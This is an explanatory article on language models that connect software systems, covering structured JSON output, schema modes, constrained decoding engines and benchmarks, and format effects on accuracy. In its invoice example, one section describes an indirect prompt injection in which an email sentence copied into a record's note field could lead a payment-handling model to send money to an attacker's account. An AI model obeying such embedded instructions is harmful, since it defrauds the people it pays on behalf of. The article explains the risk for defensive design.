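# Language models as interfaces between software systems: structured output, tool calls and messages between models

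## What does it mean for a language model to connect software systems?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units of text (often fragments of words), and estimates which token is likely to come next. It adds one token and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The model produces all its output this way, whether a sonnet, a database query or a payment order. Companies now place such models between pieces of software that once exchanged data directly. One program sends text to a model, and another program or model acts on the text that comes back.

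A language model trained only to continue web pages is bad at connecting software systems. Given an invoice and a request for the total, it may write a second invoice. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, then ranked answers from the model. A second model learned to predict those rankings and scored the first model's output during further training. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The requests came mostly from people experimenting on a web page. Nearly half asked for free writing, and only 1.9% asked for extraction, the task of pulling stated facts out of a document. Software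 that used the model for extraction therefore relied on a skill that OpenAI had trained mainly for people typing their own requests.

Each time a model produces output, its input is one sequence of tokens, called its context. Applications assemble the context from messages and give each message a role, a label for where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has roles for the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model's own output) and tools (the output of other programs). The model cannot set these roles itself. The user role also covers any other data the developer wants to give the model, so a stranger's email can have the same label as a request from the person in charge.

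### Fixed grammars and free text

Two programs can exchange data only if their programmers have agreed on the format and on what the data mean. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) uses the standard terms "syntactic interoperability" for agreement on format and "semantic interoperability" for agreement on meaning. Programs can easily share a format without sharing a meaning. For example, two accounting systems may both store an amount as a number with two decimals but differ on whether it includes tax.

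Much software exchanges data in JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) gives the whole grammar in a few pages. A value is a string of characters, a number, true, false, null, an ordered list of values, or an object, which is a set of named values inside curly brackets. A schema restricts this for a particular purpose by specifying which names an object must contain and what type of value belongs under each. Neither the grammar nor the schema defines what the values mean. Programmers document the meaning, argue about it, and then write code that interprets the values the same way every time.

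A language model needs none of this agreement in advance. It can accept an invoice in Polish, one with the total in the covering letter, or one that calls the payee "us". It can also output nearly anything in reply. *LIDL* (2026), a paper on finding defects in software that contains a model, states that the behaviour of such software depends on prompts, model outputs and the context at run time as well as on the code. The same email can produce different records on different days even if nobody has changed the code.

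That flexibility is the reason to use a model, but people still have to agree on what the data means. If "amount" should include tax, somebody now has to say so in the prompt or the schema, and the model has to apply the rule each time it processes an invoice.

### From a shared layer to glue code

*Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes MetaLM, a Microsoft Research system that joined several pretrained models. This is a narrower kind of interface than a link between businesses' computers. Encoders, which are models specialised for images or passages of text, turned their input into vectors, or lists of numbers. A connector layer converted the vectors to the size the language model needed, and the language model wrote out the answer. The paper calls the language model a "universal task layer" because it can handle any task whose result can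 be described in words. Inside MetaLM, the encoders passed vectors rather than words to the language model, and the team had to train them to work together. Users gave instructions in natural language, which could serve "as a programming language" for the models underneath.

Within a year the inner connections were text too. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to direct models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without retraining any of them. ChatGPT turned a user's request into a JSON list of tasks, each with a name, a number, its arguments and the earlier tasks it depended on. The models' written descriptions would not all fit in one context, so the surrounding software discarded models of the wrong type and kept the most downloaded of the rest. ChatGPT then read the remaining descriptions and picked a model for each task. In May of that year, *Interactive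 Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed an existing field of research on language models that exchange messages with people, databases, tools and one another.

Businesses connect software systems with glue code, which fetches data from one system, renames and converts the fields, and passes them to the next. Marro and Torr argue that language models can take over this work by acting as a "universal adapter" that finds out what two services offer, infers which fields correspond, and writes the connecting code when it is needed. In their position paper, they say a handful of prompts can replace weeks of engineering, which seems more like a forecast than a measured result. They also expect problems, including new security holes and less human oversight of the data passing between systems.

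A language model can connect software systems in two ways. It can write an adapter once, which then runs as ordinary code that a programmer can read and test. Or it can stay between the systems and translate every message itself, which is the only option when the messages have no fixed form, such as suppliers' emails.

### Parsers, interpreters and other models

What can go wrong with a model's output depends heavily on what receives it.

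A parser turns text into a data structure, or reports an error if the text breaks the grammar. False information is harder to notice when the text follows the grammar, because the parser can't detect it. Bray warns that the result is unpredictable if an object contains the name "amount" twice. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return both, so two programs can accept the same message but read different amounts from it.

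An interpreter executes the text a model sends it. A database engine runs queries, an operating system's shell runs commands, and a browser runs JavaScript, so a bad output becomes an action. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software security risks, describes a chat feature that writes database queries for its users. If a user asks for a query that deletes every table and the model writes one, the engine runs it unless something checks it first. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends.

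Text that is safe to parse can be dangerous to execute. Because JSON took its syntax from JavaScript, a programmer can read most JSON by passing it to JavaScript's eval function, which executes whatever it receives. In the JSON standard, Bray calls this generally an unacceptable security risk, since the text might contain code along with the data.

Another language model interprets the text more loosely, in the everyday sense of the word. The text becomes part of the model's context and influences what it writes next. The model doesn't check the text against a formal grammar, so it has no grounds to reject it as malformed. It can fail as a human reader can, by misunderstanding a message or by following instructions it was only supposed to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this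 with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks for the data, so the database engine never mistakes the data for a command. A language model has no equivalent of these blanks. Inside the model, David C argues, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can and do train models to give less weight to instructions in some parts of the context, but this only makes a model less likely to follow them, without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

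These consumers often all use the same piece of output, one after another. When a model calls a tool, a program parses the call and runs it, and the result goes back into a model's context.

### One invoice, four outcomes

Suppose Calder Paper, a supplier, emails an invoice to a small publisher. The invoice lists paper at £10,400.00, value-added tax of £2,080.00 and a total of £12,480.00. It also includes an order number and a payment deadline of 15 January 2027.

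The publisher uses two models. The reader model receives the email together with a schema and an instruction to fill it in, with "amount" meaning the total including tax. It has no access to money. Its whole output is a record:

```json
{
  "payee": "Calder Paper",
  "amount": 12480.00,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "due_date": "2027-01-15",
  "note": "Order 7731"
}
```

An ordinary program parses the record, checks it against the schema and puts it in the acting model's context, along with the publisher's payment rules. The acting model never receives the email. It can refer the invoice to a person or write a call to the payment tool, giving the payee, amount, currency and date. The tool also accepts a bank account number, and uses the account on file if none is given. Here the record is correct and the invoice falls within the rules, so the acting model calls the tool and Calder Paper gets £12,480.00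 on time.

Real systems look much like this. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes the reading half, in which a model receives an invoice's text and a schema, fills in only the requested fields and leaves missing ones empty. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders and contracts, and executing payments. The publisher has no validation agent, which makes it easier to see how far an error can spread.

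**The record does not parse.** The reader model copies the amount as the email prints it, 12,480.00, without quotation marks. JSON numbers cannot contain a thousands separator, so the parser reads 12 as the whole amount and treats the comma as the end of the field. It then reports an error because it finds 480.00 where the next field's name should be. The program makes no payment and can call the reader model again. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad practices in software built around language models, includes expecting typed fields from a model without enforcing any format. The results it lists include broken parsers and silent truncation that passes for success. Silent truncation is worse, because a homemade repair routine that kept only the text before the error would leave the publisher paying £12. Constrained decoding can prevent this kind of failure by blocking, as the model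 writes, any token that would break the grammar.

**The record parses but the amount is wrong.** The reader model takes the figure before tax and writes 10400.00. The parser and the schema check both accept it, because it is a valid JSON number under the correct name. The figure also appears in the email. A stricter schema would not help much. *JSON Schema*, the draft standard by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), allows validation to depend only on the schema and the document under test, so it cannot consult the email. Somebody would have to build a separate check to compare the record with the email. The acting model receives a plausible sum from a known supplier and pays £2,080 too little.

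Tests from early 2026 suggest that wrong values are a more common problem than invalid output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for getting the values right was 83.0% on text and 67.2% on images. The image score matters because many invoices arrive as scans. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, found one domain in which 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed. It also found that no frontier model in the test produced valid output for a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. The publisher's record has five fields, so it should nearly always parse. A clearly printed total is presumably easier to extract than most of what these benchmarks contain, but a model could still pick the wrong figure from an invoice with three candidates.

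**A correct record can carry an instruction to the acting model.** This time the email contains an extra sentence telling whoever handles the payment that the supplier has changed banks and the money should go to a new account. The reader model copies this sentence into the note field. The record is valid, since a JSON string can hold almost any characters, and comparing it with the email would reveal no errors, since every value matches. A parser or database would handle the note like any other string. The acting model, however, takes the sentence into its context next to the publisher's own rules, and it has a tool that accepts an account number. If it enters the new account's number, this indirect prompt injection will have let someone who never had access to the payment system redirect a payment.

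Under OpenAI's rules, the acting model should ignore the sentence, because tool output and quoted text carry no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. But this protection depends partly on the program in between. If that program pastes the record into a user message as plain, unquoted text, then under the same rules any instruction in it becomes one the model may have to follow. OpenAI also says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document that contains these rules.

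The publisher also can't delete every request from the note field, because Calder Paper might have asked there for the payment to quote order 7731, and the acting model should do that.

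## How can a text generator be made to produce output a program can parse?

A record that does not parse has the most complete remedy of all the things that can go wrong with Calder Paper's invoice. The publisher can ask the reader model for JSON, but asking does not guarantee valid JSON. It can also check each answer and ask again when the check fails, or turn on an API setting that returns only valid JSON. The strictest method, constrained decoding, prevents the model from choosing invalid tokens as it writes.

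### Asking, checking and asking again

A developer who relies on the prompt alone includes the schema in it and tells the model to reply only with JSON. Nothing forces the model to comply, so most developers add a validator, a program that checks the reply against the schema. If the reply fails, the software sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this arrangement on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each run answered a question in three steps, with a separate schema for each step and up to three retries. On the first try, 75.7% of the outputs passed. With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Failure rates varied widely between models. Only 3.5% of attempts by gpt-5.6-sol failed, compared with 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the study's 1,126 failures.

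In the most common failure, which occurred 681 times, the model wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that makes text display as code. A strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Removing a fence takes a line or two of code, but when Verma did this, only 48.0% of the fenced outputs passed. Nearly all the rest also broke a length limit. The validator had stopped at the parsing error before checking length, so the error message it sent back reported only invalid JSON.

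This affected Haiku's retries, because the model fenced all 475 of its first attempts. It soon stopped after receiving the error, but 24 steps still ran out of retries, all because a text field was too long. In 23 of them, the model had received the length error only once before its last attempt. Verma advises stripping the fence first and then reporting any remaining errors, although the study did not test whether that would fix the failed steps. Most of gpt-4o's failures, by contrast, were copies of the schema itself rather than data that fitted it.

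Retrying is also slow and expensive when a model fails often. Haiku needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with the three it would have needed without failures.

### JSON mode and schema modes

JSON mode is an API setting that makes a model return valid JSON. It does not ensure that the JSON follows a schema, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*. The publisher's reader model could return valid JSON with the string "12,480.00" in a field named "total" when the program needs a number in a field named "amount".

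A schema mode closes this gap. The developer sends a schema with the request, and the provider makes the model's output follow it. OpenAI launched such a mode on 6 August 2024, according to Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes code libraries that convert a programmer's data types into a schema and convert the reply back into those types. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) says that the company released its schema mode in public beta on 14 November 2025 and made it generally available on 4 February 2026.

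OpenAI says responses will always adhere to the supplied schema, so developers need not validate or retry badly formatted ones. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees "schema-compliant responses through constrained decoding". But both providers accept only part of JSON Schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and string length among the rules that Claude's structured output mode does not support. Anthropic offers libraries that remove an unsupported rule from the schema and write it into the field's description. The rule is then only a request in the prompt, so the developer still needs a validator to enforce it.

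Schema modes also delay the first request that uses a new schema, because the provider has to process the schema before the model can use it. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders giving this delay as one reason the strict setting is off by default. Anthropic keeps a processed schema for 24 hours after its last use. A publisher that sends the same five-field schema with every invoice would rarely notice the delay, but an application that creates a new schema for every request would face it each time.

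### How constrained decoding works

Before the model writes anything, an engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every string the schema permits. As the model writes, the engine tracks the text's position in the grammar. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the engine produces a mask, a list with a 1 for each token that leaves at least one way to finish the text and satisfy the grammar, and a 0 for every other token (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*).

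The software then removes the blocked tokens and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1:

$$p'(v \mid x, t_{1:k}) = \frac{m_v \; p(v \mid x, t_{1:k})}{\sum_{u \in V} m_u \; p(u \mid x, t_{1:k})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens written so far, *V* is the vocabulary, *p* is the model's probability for a token before masking and *m* is that token's entry in the mask. The software samples the next token from *p′*, the engine updates its position in the grammar, and the cycle repeats. In practice, engines apply the mask to the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, setting each blocked token's score to minus infinity. This gives the token a probability of zero, so the result is the same.

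Suppose a program needs to know only whether somebody has already paid an invoice. Its schema has one field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "paid": { "type": "boolean" } },
  "required": ["paid"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the grammar allows no spaces, only `{"paid":true}` and `{"paid":false}` fit this schema. In this example, the model's whole vocabulary is `{"`, `paid`, `":`, `true`, `true}`, `false`, `yes`, `null`, `}` and a token that ends the output.

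At the start, the mask allows only `{"`, since no other token can begin either string. After that it allows only `paid`, and then only `":`. The model has no choice in any of these steps. At the fourth step it does:

| Token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `yes` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `true` | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `true}` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| `false` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
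| `null` | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The three permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.40. If it samples `true`, the next mask allows only `}`. If it samples `true}`, the object is complete and the next mask allows only the end token.

The masked probabilities favour true by three to one, which agrees with the model's most probable token, `yes`, in suggesting that the invoice was paid. But the meaning of `yes` plays no part in the calculation. If the most probable token had been one for "unknown", the odds would have been the same, and the program would still have received true or false with no sign of uncertainty.

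### Tokens that cross grammar symbols

A conventional parser works on grammar symbols such as brackets, strings and numbers. A language model's vocabulary is based on statistics about which characters often occur together, so a token can cover several symbols or only a fragment of one. The token `true}` is awkward because it covers two symbols, the value and the closing bracket. The opening token `{"` covers a bracket and the quotation mark that opens the field's name.

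An engine that compared each token with a single symbol would wrongly block `true}`, which contains two. The engine must instead work out which sequences of symbols a token might produce from the current position, and whether the grammar allows any of them. Park and colleagues call this mismatch between tokens and symbols the main source of complexity in such engines. Their engine, GreatGramma, works out the possible sequences in advance and stores them in a table.

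They compared GreatGramma with two older engines, Outlines and SynCode, on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, using vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. Outlines prepared each grammar in under five seconds, but its module for these grammars then tested every token as the model wrote, which took 3 to 15 seconds per token. SynCode did more of the work beforehand. It took 9 to 54 minutes to prepare a grammar and then 47 to 71 milliseconds per token. GreatGramma needed 25 to 261 seconds of preparation and 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. These programming-language grammars are far larger than a schema for an invoice.

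The test also found bugs. SynCode blocked valid tokens in Go, and the XGrammar engine failed on all three languages. The guarantee from constrained decoding therefore depends on the code that computes the mask being correct.

### Why nested structures need a stack

A finite-state machine is the simplest device for tracking a position in a grammar. It has a fixed number of states and no other memory. That is enough for a regular pattern such as a date, because the machine doesn't need to store which digits it has read. After four digits it accepts only a hyphen, after the hyphen two more digits, and so on.

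No fixed number of states is enough to handle brackets that can nest to any depth. To check whether a closing bracket is valid, an engine has to track how many brackets are still open and whether the most recent of them is square or curly. A pushdown automaton does this with a stack, adding a symbol when a bracket opens and removing it when the bracket closes. A token such as `}}` is valid only if the top two entries on the stack are both open curly brackets and nothing else has to come before either closing bracket.

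The publisher's record is one object with five plain fields, so a finite-state machine can handle it. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report in *JSONSchemaBench* that Outlines converts JSON schemas into regular patterns, which such a machine can match. They also report that Outlines could not support recursive schemas, in which an item may contain items of the same type, as when a machine part contains smaller parts.

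When the output format has no nested structures, an engine that enforces it can save time by not using a stack. *WGRAMMAR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine built around finite-state machines and templates prepared in advance, for companies that know roughly what their output will look like. In one of the paper's workloads, the first token arrived after about half a second without constraints, more than 2.7 seconds with XGrammar, and more than two minutes with Outlines.

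### Making the masks cheap

A modern vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one against a grammar at every step would slow the model badly. XGrammar, released in 2024, avoids most of this work. For each position in the grammar, it sorts the tokens ahead of time into three groups: always valid, never valid, and dependent on the stack. In the boolean example, after the colon, `true` is always valid and `yes` never is. If the same field could also appear inside a larger object, the validity of `true}}` would depend on how many objects were open. While the model is writing, XGrammar looks up the stored results for the first two groups and checks only the third, which is small.

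That sorting is worthwhile if the grammar stays the same, but it is a burden when schemas arrive with each request, as they do when an application offers a model a changing set of tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *XGrammar-2* with requests that each drew 10, 100 or 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar occurred twice, so storing complete grammars saved nothing. With 100 tools per request, however, 79.9% of the grammars' parts had occurred before.

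XGrammar-2 therefore stores the masks for parts of grammars and reuses them across requests. It also postpones much of the sorting for each position until the model reaches it, which avoids preparing positions the model never visits. The model can write freely until it produces a particular tag, such as a function's name, and XGrammar-2 then applies the grammar for what follows.

The last big speedup comes from merging most of the nearly identical positions that repetition creates. A rule allowing a string of up to 400 characters, for example, can create hundreds of them, one for each character. On the schemas from JSONSchemaBench, Li and colleagues found that preparation took almost five seconds on average without any of XGrammar-2's techniques and about five milliseconds with all of them. The time to create each mask rose from 46 to 126 millionths of a second, still much less than the several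 milliseconds a model usually takes to produce a token.

The total time that constraints add depends on the engine, the grammar and the hardware. Geng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on one Nvidia A100 processor, handling one request at a time, and compared only schemas that every engine could process. On schemas for function calls, the model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints. The grammar module of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, raised the median to 30.0 milliseconds. Outlines raised it to 30.3 milliseconds, after taking 3.5 seconds to compile the schema. An engine called Guidance lowered the median to 6.4 milliseconds. When the grammar permits only one continuation, as it does for `paid` and `":` in the example above, Guidance inserts the text without running the model.

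XGrammar-2's developers report that constraints added no more than 6% to the total time in their own tests, with models of up to 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia RTX 5090. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, tested the same engine on an Nvidia H100 and found that single requests across 100 JSON schemas took 5% to 19% longer with constraints than without, depending on the model. The slowdown was much greater for Bython, a version of Python that marks blocks of code with curly brackets. Llama-3.2-3B took 12.55 seconds per Bython answer with constraints and 1.39 seconds without.

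Sullivan and Koller cut the Bython time to 1.76 seconds by grouping tokens that the grammar treats identically and checking only one from each group. For JSON, Llama's 128,256 tokens fall into about 255 groups. Grouping takes more time than it saves on a simple schema used once, so it helps most with a complicated grammar that an application reuses often.

### How many real schemas the engines can enforce

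An engine's speed matters only if the engine can handle the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* collects 9,558 schemas that people wrote for real purposes. Most came from public code on GitHub, and others came from sources including the cluster-management system Kubernetes and The Washington Post's publishing software. Geng and colleagues sorted the GitHub schemas by size, from fewer than 10 fields to more than 500, and excluded the smallest and largest groups from their tests.

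An ideal engine would allow every string that fits a schema and block every string that does not. Nobody can test this directly because there are infinitely many possible strings. The researchers instead counted how often an engine accepted a schema without an error and how often the resulting output was valid. Dividing the second figure, which they call empirical coverage, by the first gives the compliance rate, an estimate of how reliably an engine produces valid output once it has accepted a schema. For the open-source engines, they used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, took one answer per schema, and allowed 40 seconds to compile the schema and 40 to generate the output.

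| Method | Medium schemas: valid output | Medium: compliance rate | Hard schemas: valid output | Hard: compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 69% | 87% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 57% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 52% | 66% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 29% | 40% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 12% | 92% | 9% | 100% |

The medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500. On simple function signatures, all the open-source engines reached at least 93%. OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but did very well on those it accepted, though its results are not strictly comparable because it used a different and much larger model. Google's Gemini accepted fewer than 1% of the schemas in most of the groups. Outlines often timed out.

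For a program that makes payments, an engine that rejects a schema at the start is better than one that accepts it and silently ignores one of its rules. A developer who gets an error message can simplify the schema. When Geng and colleagues ran the four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories of tests and refused to compile schemas in three. Guidance let through invalid data in only one category but refused to compile schemas in 25.

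Some rules are much harder to enforce than others. The researchers went through each engine's documentation as it stood in late 2024:

| Rule in the schema | Schemas that use it | Engines that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| A string matches a pattern | 1,829 | Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar |
| Exactly one of several alternatives fits | 1,437 | None |
| A string has a minimum or maximum length | 1,388 | Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines |
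| A whole number lies within a range | 1,217 | Guidance, llama.cpp, XGrammar |
| The data must not fit a given description | 670 | None |
| A decimal number lies within a range | 123 | Guidance |
| A list contains no duplicates | 117 | None |

Constraints are often hard to enforce because of what the engine would have to remember. To prevent duplicates, it would have to compare each new item with every earlier one, but a stack gives access only to its top entry. To ensure that exactly one alternative fits, it would have to show that all the others fail. Length limits are easy in principle but multiply the number of positions, a problem XGrammar-2 has since reduced. Providers have also improved their support, and Anthropic says its general release supports more complex schemas than the beta did.

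These gaps are the strongest argument for the older method of checking the output and asking again if it fails. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 study of 9,558 real-world schemas, found that popular constrained-decoding engines covered as few as 50% of them. Giving the model its validation errors as feedback reached 95% coverage, usually adding one to three seconds per schema. A validator checks the complete text, so it can apply rules that no context-free grammar (the kind a pushdown automaton can track) can express.

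That result probably depends on the format being JSON, which is abundant in models' training data, as the study points out. The Bython tests support this. The three models Sullivan and Koller tried wrote valid Bython between 2% and 13% of the time without constraints, and 43% to 72% of the time with them. Asking again is a good plan if the model nearly always writes the format correctly, but not if it rarely does. A developer can also combine the two methods, using the engine to enforce the structure and the validator to check everything else.

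### Truncation and refusal

Even a perfect mask guarantees only that the text so far could still become valid. If the model reaches its output limit halfway through a record, the result is a fragment. Sullivan and Koller allowed 500 tokens per answer, and Qwen3-4B produced valid JSON in 96.9% of cases with constraints and 100% without them. They attribute such shortfalls to the token limit.

Constraints can make runaway output harder to stop. Willison quotes Sanders saying that failures in OpenAI's JSON and schema modes are "rarer but more catastrophic", because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. For example, JSON's grammar permits any amount of white space between symbols, so a mask based on the full grammar would always allow another space there.

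Refusals are the other exception. If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, Anthropic lets the refusal override the schema, so the text may not fit it. The response still has HTTP status code 200, which means success, and the customer still pays for the tokens. The program has to read a separate field that shows whether the model stopped normally, refused or reached a length limit. OpenAI also marks refusals in a way software can detect. A careful program checks these signals before parsing the output.

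### A valid record with the wrong amount

None of this stops the reader model from reporting £10,400 instead of £12,480. After the model writes the `1`, the next token might be `0` or `2`. Both are digits, so the mask allows both. Scaling up their probabilities doesn't change the ratio between them, so if the model was three times as likely to choose the wrong `0` as the correct `2` before the mask, it still is afterwards.

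In Sullivan and Koller's JSON test, every constrained output from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was valid, but only 81.2% matched the reference answer.

Constrained decoding can turn a visible error into a hidden one. When decoding was unconstrained, the comma in 12,480.00 caused a parse error that stopped the payment. Under constrained decoding, the model may still write 12 and then a comma, because a comma can legally end the field. The engine then blocks the 480 and allows only the name of the next field, so the publisher receives a valid record for £12. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which an engine blocks the comma in 89,000 and the model writes 890000. Researchers disagree about how much such interference affects accuracy in general.

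A validator could catch some of these errors if the publisher added fields for the net amount and the tax, and had ordinary code check that they add up to the total. Verma notes that JSON Schema has no equivalent for checks across several fields, so they have to run after the model has finished. This check would catch both the £12 record and the £10,400 one, as long as the model copied the net amount and the tax correctly. It would miss a record whose figures all came from an older invoice quoted further down in the same email.

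## Does a required format make the answer worse?

Masking can turn 12,480.00 into 12 because of the comma. Since 2024, researchers have also argued over whether a model reasons less well when it has to answer in a fixed format. A developer who wants JSON often both asks for it in the prompt and has the decoder block tokens that would break the format. Early experiments measured different combinations of these two effects, which explains much of the disagreement.

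### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. Their models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. On reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format restrictions became stricter, and JSON mode usually did worst. In one of these tasks, Last Letter, models must join the last letters of four names. Llama-3-8B scored 38 percentage points lower on it in JSON than in free text, although only 0.15% of its JSON failed to parse. When the models only had to choose from a list of categories, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

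Part of the loss came from the order of the fields rather than from JSON syntax. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answer field before the reason field in every Last Letter response, so it gave each answer before working through any of the letters.

Kurt argues in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was also unfair. He works at .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, so he had a stake in the result. The free-text prompt described the expected answer. Llama-3-8B produced some of the worst JSON results from a prompt with an instruction to use "the tool", but the prompt didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format with a worked example and ran the tasks again. The model scored higher with constrained decoding than without it on all three tasks, by 77% to 73% on Last Letter, 78% to 77% on school mathematics, and 44% to 41% on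 Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks objects through a series of swaps.

Kurt tested a narrower claim than Tam and colleagues made. Castillo (2024) points out in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that on two of the tasks, the prompts asked for JSON whether or not the decoder enforced it. The rerun therefore showed that blocking invalid tokens did no harm once the prompt asked for JSON, but it could not show that asking for JSON was harmless.

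Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unconstrained model could answer in plain text, and still found no real loss from constraining Llama-3-8B. But GPT-4o-mini's score on Shuffled Objects fell from 95.1% in free text to 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 92.7% to 65.9%.

### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the two effects separately. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then, where the provider allowed it, with the same prompt and a mask that enforced the format. Their schemas put a reasoning field before the answer field, which avoided the problem GPT-3.5 Turbo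 had in 2024.

Six of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters. They had between 3 and 32 billion parameters each, and on the reasoning tasks their averages were:

| Condition | Outputs in the required format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The researchers also extracted answers from outputs that did not parse, so the number of correct answers could exceed the number in the right format. Requesting a format lowered scores by about four points, and enforcing it lowered them by less than two more.

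The researchers also tested all 72 combinations of open model, reasoning task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt only requested the format. In the other three, a loss appeared only under the mask. Most of the gap remained when the prompt included examples or a description of the schema. Requests for LaTeX also made the models' writing worse, even when the judge saw the text without the markup.

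Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost few or no points when prompted to use a format, and some of them scored higher on the logic puzzles. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models did better because of training on structured output or because of better training in general.

A more demanding schema can bring the loss back. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 hard mathematics problems. The model scored 90.3% with a short schema that had one reasoning field, and 55.3% with a nested schema that had fields for known values, an approach and verified steps. Most of that drop came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off about half of the longer answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the score rose to 84.0%, fairly close to the 88.7% in free text. But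 GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without running out of tokens.

The evidence on stronger models is limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the nested schema, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the schema condition later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

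### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by using two calls. The model first answered in free text, with no mention of a format, then converted its answer to the required format in the second call. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

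Both methods probably work because a model solves a hard problem partly by writing out the steps, and a request for a format changes how much it writes. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same questions, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time. The format was most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when it made the text much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length hardly changed. The pattern was almost the same with and without a mask.

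This effect is largely absent from hidden thinking. Its length depended much more on the question's difficulty than on the format, and at most about 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. When the model starts writing the JSON, it mostly copies an answer that is already in its context.

The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and can introduce copying errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama-3-8B. It may also be unnecessary for simple work. Lee and colleagues chose tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and they expect smaller effects when a model only extracts facts. Reading the clearly printed total on Calder Paper's invoice is much closer to extraction.

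### Valid records with wrong answers

Small models, which companies use on phones and cheap servers, can lose more accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax* (May 2026), Ray gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Ray first asked for JSON in the prompt, then enforced a schema with only an answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

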